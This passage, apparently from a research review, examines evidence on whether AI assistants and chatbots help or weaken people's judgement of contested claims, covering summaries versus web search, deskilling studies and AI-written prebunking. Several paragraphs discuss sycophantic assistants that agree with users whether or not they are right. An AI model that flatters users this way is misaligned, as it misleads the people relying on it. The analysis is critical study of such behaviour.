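One participant's experience comes closer to showing the effect of not reading the evidence. After the chatbot answered the question about antioxidants, this person asked it which studies supported the claim, and reached the correct answer. Nobody else asked the chatbot for evidence. Across the whole study, however, people who tried to verify claims were no more likely to be right than those who didn't (a correlation of 0.03). The most common method was to judge a website by its name or origin, which can be quick and useful but doesn't show whether the page reports the evidence correctly.

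Researchers could measure premature convergence directly by letting people stop when they wished, recording their verdict, and then showing them strong evidence they could have opened with one more click. None of the experiments in this section did this.

### Shallower knowledge

Other studies test how well people understand a topic after reading an AI summary. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants typically learned about a practical subject, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, using either a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google search. They then wrote advice for a friend. Melumad explains in an article for PsyPost that participants could use their assigned tool for as long as they liked.

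Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* reports that people who had used a chatbot wrote shorter advice, with fewer facts and less variation from person to person. The researchers also showed the advice to 1,501 people who did not know how its writers had learned about the topic. These readers found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to Price (2025) in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search*.

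Melumad and Yun attribute the difference to effort. A person who follows links has to find, compare and combine the relevant points, whereas a summary presents the finished result. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow* reports that some of the experiments gave both groups the same facts, and knowledge from the chatbot was still shallower. This rules out the explanation that the chatbot's answers simply contained less information.

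If both groups had the same facts in front of them, the chatbot users' knowledge was shallower because they took in less of what they had, not because they converged prematurely and missed an important piece of evidence. Someone with shallow knowledge can still be right about whether a claim is true. Luettgau and colleagues found that assistant users and searchers learned to tell true statements from false ones about equally well. The two results are compatible, because recognising a true statement takes less understanding than writing useful advice.

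Shallow knowledge may matter more when someone later meets a counterargument. If a friend mentions a laboratory study of ginger and cancer, a person can answer better if they have read why results in a dish often fail in patients than if they remember only that ginger doesn't cure cancer. These experiments did not test this. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants also had little reason to try hard, because their pay did not depend on the quality of their advice.

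### One-sided questions

People can also miss evidence because of how they ask. Someone who suspects that a food is harmful may search for its dangers, while someone who likes it may search for its benefits. A search engine that matches these words closely will give each person results that support what they already think. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, tested this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants in total, covering health, financial, social and political topics. The studies used Google, ChatGPT, an AI-powered version of Bing, and search engines and chatbots that the researchers built.

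People's existing beliefs influenced the terms they searched for, and the narrow results limited how much those beliefs changed. In two of the studies, prompting people to allow for this themselves had little effect. In two others, researchers changed the search engine or chatbot to give a broader answer than the user had asked for, and people updated their beliefs more. Participants rated the broader search results just as useful and relevant as ordinary ones, according to Scientific American.

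Here the assistant could be better than ordinary search. Search results mostly match the query, but an assistant can respond to a one-sided question by adding the other side's evidence. Broader answers don't guarantee more accurate beliefs, though. If a person already believes something true, an answer that gives equal space to a weak counterargument may move them away from it. The benefit depends on whether the assistant weights each side by the strength of its evidence.

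*Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), an early experiment, found that people asked more biased questions in conversational search than in traditional web search. An assistant that shared their opinion increased this bias, and one that took the opposite view did little to reduce it. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) cite the experiment in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* as evidence that ChatGPT may reinforce confirmation bias. However, the experiment used an earlier generation of assistants and mainly examined what people looked for, not whether their beliefs became less accurate.

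Users may also stop looking when a sycophantic assistant agrees with them, because they rarely know how readily it agrees and may treat its agreement as independent support. Suppose an assistant agrees with a user's view 90% of the time when the view is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. Its agreement should multiply the odds that the user is right by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so a user who was 50% sure should become 60% sure. If the assistant agrees equally often in both cases, the user should become no surer.

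It is harder to establish whether sycophantic answers make people more certain or more extreme in their opinions. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the sycophantic version of GPT-4o made no detectable difference to what people learned about political topics, but people can learn the same facts and still change in these ways. The warmth experiment doesn't settle the matter either, because its warm chatbot praised the participant's question but did not adapt its answer to the participant's view.

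Sycophancy also varies between versions of an assistant. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes how users complained that a chatbot agreed with everything they said and OpenAI promised to change it. Such a change would not solve the problem of narrow searches, because an assistant that isn't sycophantic can still answer a one-sided question exactly as asked.

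### Stopping early can be right

Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers also read very little of most pages, yet they judged them better than the historians did. So stopping at a short answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues in which ChatGPT users choosing between several options visited fewer outside websites than Google users and did no worse.

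Whether it is worth checking an answer depends on how good the check is as well as how good the answer is. Let p be the share of an assistant's answers that are right. Let s be the share of its wrong answers that a check corrects, and f the share of its right answers that a check leads the user to reject. For true-or-false claims, checking every answer changes the user's accuracy by

(1 − p)s − pf,

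compared with accepting every answer. Suppose a check corrects half of the wrong answers and overturns 5% of the right ones. If the assistant is right 80% of the time, checking raises accuracy by 6 points. If it is right 95% of the time, checking lowers accuracy by about 2 points, because there are few errors to catch and many correct answers to lose.

Checking helps only if p is less than s/(s + f), which is about 91% in this example. A poor check can lower this threshold a lot. Based on the figures from Aslett and colleagues' second experiment, searching for information about false articles would help only people who initially judged fewer than about 25% of them correctly. A skilled checker who corrected 90% of errors and overturned only 1% of right answers would benefit even if the assistant were right 98% of the time.

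Fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar page quickly, but they find out who is behind it before reaching a verdict. Someone who accepts an assistant's first answer saves the same time but may have skipped that step. The user loses little by stopping there if the assistant has already compared independent sources and reported them accurately, but has stopped too soon if it has summarised three copies of one press release, however many links the answer contains.

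### How much of this applies to contested claims?

Only some of these results come from claims that people dispute. The studies of narrow searches included political and health topics, and the four health questions were unfamiliar to most participants and easy to get wrong. The shopping rules, garden advice and day trips in other studies were much less contentious. The questions in the warmth experiment were uncontroversial too, but searching for the answers turned up sources that disagreed, as happens with contested claims.

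The clearest evidence of how people ask assistants about disputed subjects comes from Xue and colleagues. In November 2024, they asked a representative sample of 937 American adults to gather information from GPT-4o before a discussion with neighbours. Half of the topics were controversial (COVID-19 vaccines, climate change and immigration), and the others were artificial sweeteners, microplastics and highways. The researchers asked for at least five exchanges, so people had several chances to ask where the information came from. In the 747 conversations the researchers could analyse, only 7.2% of users asked for references.

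GPT-4o gave more links on the controversial topics, but it averaged only 0.62 links per reply across all topics, so most people who didn't ask for sources had few or none to open. The study suggests that few people will ask for sources when an assistant leaves them out. It doesn't show that only 7% of people care about sources, because an assistant that searches by default now provides links without being asked.

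It is less clear whether people check contested claims more than other claims. They may look up a disputed vaccine claim because it seems important, and Seymour and colleagues' participants said they would verify answers with real consequences. But the browsing records in the warmth experiment showed that what people say about checking is a poor guide to what they do. Pew's figures can't settle the question either, because they count searches about disputed treatments together with searches for a pharmacy's opening hours.

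## Does relying on an assistant weaken people's own judgement?

People who accept an assistant's answer without checking it save time but get less practice at checking. If they do this often, they may judge claims worse without one. The best-known evidence comes from the MIT Media Lab study mentioned in the first section, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 105 American and British adults, but 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The other 67 completed sessions of about 40 minutes in weeks 0, 2 and 4.

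Participants judged whether pictures with news captions were real or fake. One real item showed a crashed airliner that investigators had reassembled in a hangar. One fake showed a World Economic Forum gathering, with a caption about plans to exploit the world's financial systems.

In each session, participants first judged four items, two real and two fake, on their own. They then discussed each item with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for up to nine exchanges and judged the item again. Finally, they judged four new items without the chatbot. The chatbot could search the web, and the researchers had told it to persuade people who were wrong and support those who were right.

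| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same items, with the chatbot against before it | +22.4 in week 0, +15.3 in week 2, +26.1 in week 4 |
| New items straight after using the chatbot, week 4 against week 0 | −15.3 |
| Items at the start of the session, week 4 against week 0 | −6.8 (95% interval −15.3 to 1.7) |

The 15.3-point fall came almost entirely from the fake items. Accuracy on these fell by about 26 points over the four weeks, while accuracy on real items barely changed. If participants had only become more likely to call items real, their accuracy on real items should have risen. It didn't, so they also seem to have become worse at telling real from fake.

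The average gain of 21 points with the chatbot is probably an overestimate, because the researchers began with 55 items and removed the six that the chatbot had misjudged. Participants who were wrong at first switched after 81% of conversations, and those who were right kept their answer after 99%. These rates imply that accuracy rose from about 73% to 94%. If the chatbot had been just as persuasive on the six items it misjudged, the average gain across all 55 would have been about 13 points.

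### What the 15-point fall compares

The 15-point fall in unassisted performance is the difference between two scores, one from week 0 and one from week 4, both taken straight after a conversation with the chatbot. MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?* correctly describes it as a decline in performance immediately after using AI. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly reported that performance fell "compared to before the study started". Conner-Simons made a similar mistake in *Your brain on AI*, writing that people became worse at identifying fake news than they had been before.

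Accuracy at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because by then participants had not used the study's chatbot for two weeks. That accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could easily be chance. The interval also includes a loss of 15 points, so the study neither shows that people lost a lasting skill nor rules it out.

Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall after the chatbot reflects short-term dependency or fatigue, and that people partly recovered between sessions. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The two falls differ by 8.5 points, with a 95% interval of about −3.5 to 20.5 if we treat them as independent estimates, so the difference may be due to chance.

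Differences between the items could also explain some of the change. The researchers divided the 49 remaining items among the three weeks, and their analysis adjusted for differences between participants but not between items. A few unusually convincing fakes in week 4 would have lowered accuracy even if nobody's ability had changed.

### Lost skill, fatigue or less effort

At least three things could make people less accurate after using an assistant. They may have lost some of their ability, they may be tired, or they may still be able to do the task but try less hard. These explanations predict different results.

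| Explanation | Accuracy at the start of a later session | People who do the same tasks without AI | Effect of paying for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | Still lower | No similar fall | Small |
| Fatigue | Recovers | A similar fall | Some improvement |
| Reduced effort | Mostly recovers | No similar fall | Large improvement |

The MIT study provides evidence only for the first of these comparisons. It had no group without AI. Participants received a flat fee per session and a bonus for completing all three, but nothing extra for accuracy.

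Fatigue is a serious possible explanation for the fall. Participants had about 36 exchanges with the chatbot before they judged the final items. This was also true in week 0, so fatigue could explain the fall only if it grew over the month. It may have, because the novelty had worn off and the final stage was longer in the later sessions, with two repeated items added to the four new ones.

The use of pictures also limits what we can learn from the study about contested claims. The fakes were AI-generated images with AI-generated captions, and people can sometimes spot such images from odd shadows or lighting. Someone who wants to know whether ginger treats cancer can't look for clues like these. Even if people got worse at spotting fake pictures, they may not have got worse at finding out who is behind a claim or comparing sources.

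### Conversations that seemed to teach

Rani and colleagues also looked for conversational styles linked to better judgement later. They had a language model record which of 21 techniques the chatbot used in each conversation, then correlated these with accuracy on fake items. Guiding questions, such as asking which details the person could verify, were associated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy afterwards (r = 0.29). In MIT News, Danry concludes that systems that ask questions are better at getting people to learn than those that give answers.

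The correlations don't establish this. Guiding questions correlated most strongly with accuracy before the conversation (r = 0.46). The chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task and corrected the others. This would also explain why the people it gave the answer to at the start of the conversation had been less accurate beforehand (r = −0.31).

The correlation between guiding questions and later accuracy could also be due to chance. It only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.047), and 21 techniques and three measures of accuracy allow up to 63 correlations. About three of those 63 would reach the threshold even if no technique had any effect. Testing whether guiding questions affect later accuracy would require an experiment that assigns the style of conversation at random.

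The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who began sceptical and came to think the chatbot was teaching them. One complained in week 0 that it cited no sources, but by week 4 said it had taught them to compare several credible sources. The paper contrasts such reports with falling performance, but that fall is the average for all 67 participants, and these 18 may have done better or worse.

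The categories are also loose. The researchers classed another 14 people as "dependency developers", who came to rely on the chatbot passively. The main example is a participant who admitted to being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, but the paper also uses this remark to illustrate the "growing skeptics", who became more critical of the chatbot. Participants used more phrases of agreement as the month went on, but this was reasonable because the chatbot was always right.

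People can still misjudge how well they are doing. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help did not reliably outperform an unassisted group when they later played alone, but they rated their own success higher.

### Compared with people who had no AI

Churina and colleagues included the group that the MIT study lacked. Ten days after people had checked claims with the *Althea* assistant, the researchers tested them without it on claims they had not seen. Both groups of assistant users did about as well as people who had only read unrelated news, whether the assistant had given them a verdict or only evidence. People who had done their own searches instead did much better than all three of these groups.

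The researchers randomly assigned people to use the assistant or read the news, so the result is fairly good evidence that one session with an assistant does not damage people's judgement. It also suggests that people learned little from the session that they could use later. They may have missed the practice that searching would have given them, which is a different harm from losing a skill they already had.

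The searchers' advantage is less certain because they were not a randomised group, and some of them may have been better at judging claims from the start. The advantage is also surprisingly large for a single session. In the German trial of lateral reading, people who had received a lesson were no better than the controls after two weeks.

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) suggests why accurate help may teach people so little. Suppose someone claims that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. An assistant correctly says that the evidence is insufficient. A person can copy this verdict without noticing that the trial studied the wrong people. To judge the next claim alone, the person would need to know to check whom a trial studied.

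Trattner predicts that people learn mainly from the checks they attempt, including failed ones, provided they then get a correct explanation. People could therefore learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one they know makes mistakes, because they have less reason to check its answers. The difference should disappear if the task forces them to check. So far Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations.

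The effect of relying on an assistant on people's own judgement is hard to measure. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. Some saw an assistant's verdict first, some judged the evidence before seeing the verdict, and others practised with sources. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without the assistant. Those who had judged the evidence first did no better than those who had seen the verdict first, and perhaps slightly worse. The result was too imprecise to show whether the two methods differed by less than five points. The study also had no group without practice, so it can't show whether anyone's skill improved or declined.

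Experiments in other subjects give clearer evidence of an effect straight after people use AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some people GPT-5 for a series of problems, then removed it without warning for the last three. The control groups did the same problems without AI. People could skip any problem without penalty.

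| Experiment | Solved without AI: earlier AI users | Solved without AI: controls | Skipped: earlier AI users | Skipped: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the gap. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying its answers. They therefore excluded 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users. A separate pretest fixed this in the second experiment, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

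Fatigue probably doesn't explain the gap, because the controls had done at least as much work. Reduced effort probably contributed, since the AI groups skipped more problems, although this difference was not statistically significant in the second experiment. But even if the AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, that would explain only about half the gap in each experiment. They may also have tried less hard on the problems they didn't skip, or lacked the practice the controls had just had. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and did not pay them for correct answers, so we don't know how long the effect lasts or whether a reward would remove it.

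Schneider (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, found more direct evidence that practice matters. People who got feedback about the consequences of leaving work to an AI had roughly half the odds of taking its answers, and they then scored higher on a test without the AI. The feedback may also have made them try harder on the test.

Some effects on learning outlast the session. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower. This shows that they learned or remembered less new material, not that they lost an existing skill. Contested claims are often about subjects people have never studied, so learning less may matter more for judging them than losing an established skill.

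### Endoscopists after the AI is gone

Most of the evidence on established skills comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, doctors look for growths on live video, and AI can mark suspicious areas. A Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) treats this drop as a signal from a single before-and-after study, not as proof of harm.

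Others have questioned whether the doctors lost any skill, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, the study included only 19 doctors, and it didn't report how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

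*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when doctors lose access to AI. It measured how often thirteen Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
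|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times their odds in the first (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The fall in Poland corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just below that interval, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

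The results may be compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures when the researchers measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. A doctor who expects the AI to mark growths might look less carefully in procedures without it, then return to old habits once it is withdrawn completely. The MIT study may show a similar pattern, since the fall was clearer straight after people used the chatbot than two weeks later.

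But the Norwegian trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and might have been expected to improve in that time. Some also performed few procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

These results apply only loosely to contested claims. Looking for growths on a screen is more like spotting a fake picture than weighing conflicting sources. The doctors had also practised their skill hundreds or thousands of times, whereas most people have never learned to read laterally and so have less skill to lose. But an assistant may keep them from acquiring it.

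### A trial that could settle it

Trattner's protocol in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* would answer most of the open questions. Researchers would first test people without an assistant, then randomly assign them to four groups. One would see an assistant's verdict before judging each claim, and another would judge the evidence before seeing the verdict. A third would check the same kind of claims without AI, and a fourth would spend the time on something unrelated. After 7 to 14 days, everyone would judge new claims without an assistant.

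The trial needs both groups without AI, one checking claims themselves and one doing something unrelated. If assistant users did worse than the unrelated-task group, the assistant would have harmed their judgement, but if they did worse only than the group that checked claims, they would have missed useful practice. Trattner also recommends rotating the sets of claims, so that a difficult set isn't mistaken for a loss of skill, and deciding in advance what difference is too small to matter.

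Researchers could separate lost skill from fatigue and reduced effort by testing people both right after a session and at the start of a later one, and by paying a random half of them for correct answers. The test should use claims on which real sources conflict, and some of the claims should be true. Half the participants should be able to search the web during the test, because people without an assistant can usually still do that. The trial should also last for months, because researchers can learn little from one or two sessions about people who ask an assistant every day.

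Keeping the comparison groups from using AI may be the hardest part of the study, since participants could see AI summaries in search results or consult their own chatbots between sessions. Researchers could block the summaries with a browser extension during the tests and record participants' AI use at other times, but they could not expect many people to avoid AI for months.

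## Can assistants prepare people for misleading claims in advance?

People usually ask an assistant about a claim after they have seen it, but an assistant could also prepare them in advance. Inoculation, or prebunking, means warning people about a misleading claim or technique and showing them how it fails before they encounter it, whereas debunking corrects a false claim afterwards. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* gives two reasons for starting early. Fact-checks on social media often don't reach the people most vulnerable to misinformation, and a false claim can keep influencing people who have seen it corrected. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) write in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* that studies comparing the two methods disagree about which works better.

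The idea of preparing people in advance dates from the 1960s, when the American psychologist William McGuire looked for what *Psychological Inoculation against Misinformation* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2022) calls a "vaccine for brainwash". McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anyone questions, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Because people had never had to defend these beliefs, a good counterargument could easily shake them. Before hearing one, some participants read arguments that supported the belief, while others read arguments against it together with refutations. Reading the refuted arguments protected the belief better than reading the supporting ones. McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis also found that refuting some counterarguments helped people resist different ones.

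An inoculation message contains a weakened argument, much as some vaccines contain a weakened virus. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* explains that the message combines a warning, which gives people a reason to defend themselves, with a refuted example that shows them how.

McGuire's method does not require the protected belief to be true, and someone who meets an unfamiliar contested claim may have no prior belief to protect. The psychologists Sander van der Linden and Jon Roozenbeek lead much of the modern research, and they therefore try to help people recognise misleading content in general.

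### One claim or a whole technique

*Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) distinguishes issue-based inoculation, which prepares people for a particular claim, from technique-based inoculation, which prepares them for a technique used to mislead.

Suppose a health service expects the video about ginger and cancer to spread. To give people an issue-based inoculation, it would first warn them that they may soon see a video claiming ginger works better than chemotherapy. It would then present a weak version of the argument, that ginger extract killed cancer cells in a dish, and explain the flaw. Bleach also kills cells in a dish, so the result is little evidence that a patient could safely take enough ginger to shrink a tumour. People who remember this will have an answer to the ginger video, but may not have one for a video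 about magnets and arthritis.

An assistant could use technique-based inoculation against fake experts, people who appear as authorities on subjects they know little about. It would warn that advertisers and campaigners sometimes borrow authority this way, and show an old cigarette advertisement with a doctor. It would point out that a doctor may know nothing about research on smoking, that the tobacco company chose the doctor, and that the advertisement doesn't mention what most specialists think. If a retired engineer later recommends magnets for arthritis in a video, the viewer can ask what the engineer's field is, who paid for the video, and whether specialists agree. Goldman recommends that novices use the same kinds of evidence.

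Technique-based inoculation matters more for claims that nobody has foreseen, but people who know a technique still need to check whether it is being used. For example, the members of the American College of Pediatricians are doctors, and Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers had to leave its website to learn how few doctors it represents. A person who learns to suspect experts without learning to check them may also reject real ones.

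### Games and videos

The best-known technique-based inoculation is *Bad News*, the online game mentioned in the first section. Players act as fake-news producers for about 15 minutes, trying to gain followers without losing credibility. They practise six techniques: impersonation, emotional language, polarisation, conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19, covers fearmongering, fake experts and conspiracy theories.

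In the first large study of the game *Bad News*, more than 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items before and after playing. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true items changed by no more than 0.04.

Videos are easier to distribute than games. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about emotional manipulation, incoherence, false dichotomies, scapegoating and personal attacks (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). In six randomised trials with 6,464 people, the videos made participants better at recognising these techniques and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content. The researchers then tested the videos on YouTube with 22,632 users, and viewers' recognition of the techniques improved by about 5% on average. One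 of the researchers worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, which owns YouTube.

People recognise a technique more easily when a researcher asks about it than when they are scrolling. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, studied whether people who had learned about emotional manipulation would spot it unprompted, and found that inoculation had limited effect. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, had a more encouraging result. Among 2,430 people in Britain using a simulated social media platform, inoculation reduced engagement with false posts more than labelling the posts as false did.

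The effects fade without reminders. In experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, people who had played *Bad News* still gave false news lower ratings three months later if the researchers had tested them regularly. Without regular tests, the effect was no longer statistically significant after two months. *Psychological Booster Shots Targeting Memory Increase Long-Term Resistance Against Misinformation* reports five more experiments on long-term effects and recommends reminding people of the lesson.

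### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Much of this evidence concerns false news. The reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, mentioned in the first section, used five papers on the two games and also covered ratings of true news. They measured discernment as the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true item higher than a randomly chosen false one, counting a tie as half. A person who guesses scores 0.5, and a person who separates true from false perfectly scores 1.

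They calculated response bias from the hit rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F:

bias = [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF].

This measure runs from −1 for someone who calls every claim true to +1 for someone who calls every claim false. For the reader in the first section who became more sceptical but no more discerning, it would rise from −0.22 to 0.42.

| Study and activity | People | Discernment before and after | Response bias before and after |
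|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, *Bad News* | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| 2020, *Bad News* | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| 2020, control group | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 2021, *Bad News* | 58 | 0.88, 0.88 | −0.16, 0.14 |
| 2021, *Go Viral!* | 151 | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| 2021, control group for *Go Viral!* | 235 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

In these studies, players became more inclined to call news false, but their discernment rose by at most 0.03. The *Go Viral!* control group gained almost as much discernment as the players. The large 2019 study found a reliable gain, but *Re-examining the bad news game* argues that its items were not comparable. The two true headlines had received so much coverage that many participants already rated them near the top of the scale.

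*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent replication of an earlier experiment. Four teams of Canadian students tested 353 participants in total, using eight true posts where the original had three. Among people who played *Bad News*, belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true posts fell by 0.51, and players did not get better at telling true posts from false ones.

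One explanation is that the techniques also appear in true news. *An Inductive Learning Intervention to Improve News Veracity Discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 141,208 headlines about COVID-19 from reputable outlets, in which 52% evoked negative feelings and 30% positive ones, for a total of 82%. If 90% of false headlines were emotional, emotional language would multiply the odds that a headline is false by only 0.90/0.82, or about 1.1. A reader who thought a headline was 50% likely to be false should raise that estimate to 52%. Someone who has just learned that emotional language is a misinformation technique may raise it much more.

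In reply, supporters of inoculation cite, among other evidence, a study of 1,002 Indian adults in which the game *Bad News* improved discernment by 0.45 standard deviations. But participants judged one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the later set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports a new experiment with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the two sets in the opposite order. Average discernment was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it.

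Another reply is to improve the games. *Feedback exercises boost discernment of misinformation* found that discernment rose when players also practised judging items and learned whether they were right. The gains were small and came mainly from recognising more of the real news. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues dropped the lessons about techniques and had people practise on labelled true and false headlines. This produced a significant gain in discernment in two of three experiments, which involved 1,135 people in total. This kind of practice needs claims already known to be true or false, so it is harder to use for contested ones.

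The broadest reply is *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both improved discernment without increasing response bias. Van der Linden is a co-author.

In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Stafford praises the openness and rigour of this meta-analysis but notes that all its data come from one research group's experiments. If those experiments shared a flaw, such as false items that were unrealistically easy to spot, combining 33 of them would not remove it. Stafford also points to an independent 2024 study in which people became more sceptical but no better at telling true from false. The meta-analysis made Stafford more inclined to think that inoculation works, but left some doubt.

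Technique-based inoculation therefore probably improves discernment somewhat on the kinds of items its developers use. Whether it helps with ordinary news is less clear, and the independent tests of *Bad News* described here found no improvement in discernment. The dispute will probably continue until researchers outside both camps test the games and videos on a large, varied set of true and false stories.

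### Prebunking written by AI

Issue-based inoculation requires someone to write a new message for every rumour. *Prebunking Elections Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a language model to draft these messages. People review a template once, and the model can then adapt it quickly to new rumours, according to WashU's *Betsy Sinclair Publishes New Article on AI and Misinformation*. The researchers tested the resulting articles on 4,293 American voters and found no evidence that they worked less well than articles written by people.

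*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared articles with conversations in a preregistered experiment around the 2024 American presidential election. Van der Linden is one of its four authors, so it is not an independent test of inoculation, but random assignment and a control group make the result harder to bias.

The experiment began with 5,432 registered voters between 24 October and 4 November 2024. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two topics: non-citizens voting in Arizona and Nevada, or dead and impossibly old people on voter registers. They also randomly assigned each person to prebunking or to a control group, which got material on making a voting plan and on voting rights for people with criminal convictions. About 88% of participants used a chatbot and the rest read articles. Everyone then read two published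 articles that made the false claims, and rated their agreement with the claims from 0 to 10. Between 11 and 15 November, after the election, 4,385 of them answered the questions again.

GPT-4o wrote the articles and ran the chatbot. One part of the chatbot classified each user message, for example as an answer, an objection or an attempt to derail the conversation. Another kept track of a fixed script, and a third wrote the reply. The chatbot introduced each rumour, presented the refutation from the matching article, and asked what the user thought. It could also use facts from the US government's cybersecurity agency and answer follow-up questions.

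The table gives the difference between the prebunking and control groups, with articles and conversations combined.

| Outcome (0–10 scale) | Straight afterwards | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false claims on the person's own topic | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in false claims on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

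After reading the false articles, the control group believed the claims 0.19 points more than at the start, while the prebunking group believed them 0.13 points less. The immediate effect was about 0.3 points each for Democrats, independents and Republicans. Roughly 60% of the effect remained after the election, but the margin of error runs from a very small remaining effect to no fading at all.

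The effect is about a third as large as the smallest average fall in the standard debunking dialogues, about 11 points out of 100. Those dialogues involved only believers, whereas Linegar and colleagues included everyone. Democrats already rated the claims at 2.5 out of 10, so their ratings had less room to fall.

The result for confidence in the vote count is harder to interpret. The later difference of 0.08 is too imprecise to show whether the first gain disappeared. Donald Trump's win between the two measurements also raised Republicans' confidence by about one point relative to Democrats', several times the effect of the prebunking.

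### Did conversation beat the article?

The estimates for each format, measured straight afterwards, give little support to the researchers' prediction that the chatbot would work better than the article.

| Outcome | Article | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false claims on the person's own topic | −0.61 (±0.31) | −0.27 (±0.11) |
| Belief in false claims on the other topic | −0.64 (±0.52) | −0.42 (±0.19) |
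| Confidence in the national vote count | 0.00 (±0.20) | +0.16 (±0.07) |

(The figures in brackets are 95% margins of error.)

The article's estimated effect on belief was more than twice the chatbot's for the person's own topic and about one and a half times the chatbot's for the other topic, but the article groups included only 624 people. In an analysis that weighted participants to resemble American voters, the difference for the person's own topic narrowly missed statistical significance. The chatbot may have raised confidence in the vote count more than the article did, but that difference could also be due to chance.

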